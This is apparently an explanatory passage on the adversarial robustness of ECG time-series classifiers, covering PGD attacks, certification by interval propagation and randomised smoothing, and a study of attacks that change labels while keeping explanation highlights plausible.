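The researchers ran PGD with the same settings in two software libraries. The attack failed on 83.8% of windows in one and 79.4% in the other, so at least 13 windows that had seemed safe were not. When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a given recording x and radius r by proving that

the classifier gives x + δ the same label as x, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

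For a linear classifier, the earlier calculation proves that no attack with an ε below about 0.31 can flip the label of the heartbeat with a score of 1.5.

Neural networks are harder to certify. A common approach is to push ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If the lowest possible logit for the current label is above the highest possible logit for every other label, the label cannot change. But the ranges include combinations of values that can't occur together, and they tend to widen at every layer, so the method may fail to certify a robust classifier. Exact methods avoid this, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

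Another approach is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all noisy copies would get the winning label, the vote cannot change within an L2 radius of

r = σ · z(p)

where z is the same function as in the formula for d′. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.23. For a 96-sample heartbeat, that covers a change of 0.024 at every sample, or roughly one pixel on the 300-pixel plot. It also covers a single spike of 0.23, which is about 12 pixels high. (Software can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.)

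The collimator study has no certificates. Z-normalisation makes certification harder because verification tools need special approximations for steps that divide by a value computed from the input. Certifying only the network after the normalisation would be easier, but the radius would then apply to normalised values and include inputs that the system can never receive.

A certificate doesn't cover changes outside its radius, visible or not. For example, delaying a recording by one sample can leave the curve looking the same but move it far outside the radius, so the label may change. Small delays are easy to check directly, because shifting the recording by up to two samples in either direction gives only four new versions, and a program can classify them all. Covering delays combined with noise would require a separate certificate for each version.

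A certificate also proves only that the label is stable. If the classifier labels an abnormal heartbeat as normal, the certificate guarantees that perturbations within the certified limit will not change that wrong label.

### Explanations that still look right

Some systems show a reviewer which parts of a series led to the label, so they can check the reasoning without studying the whole recording. An attack that scatters these highlights over the series might alert the reviewer. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, from February 2026, shows that an attacker can avoid being detected this way by changing the label while keeping the highlights on the part that supported the original, correct label.

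The study scores how well the highlights match that part, with 1 as a perfect match. On a synthetic dataset, ordinary PGD produced the attacker's chosen label 85% of the time, but the match was only 0.26. The new attack had the same success rate and a match of 0.85. It succeeded 94% to 95% of the time on ECGs with three explanation methods, but only about 20% of the time on brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset.

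The ECG results are worse for explanations than the paper's main comparison suggests. With one explanation method, the match was 0.64 both after PGD, which is not designed to control the highlights, and after random changes that rarely affected the label. A reviewer relying on the highlights would have had little warning of even an ordinary attack.

The attacker in these tests had full access to both the classifier and the explanation method, which an outsider would rarely have. The researchers judged plausibility by how well the highlights matched the chosen part, without asking any reviewers. Each value could move by up to 10% of the recording's range, which is 30 pixels on a plot 300 pixels high. A cardiologist who looked at the curve instead of the highlights might well have noticed a change that large.
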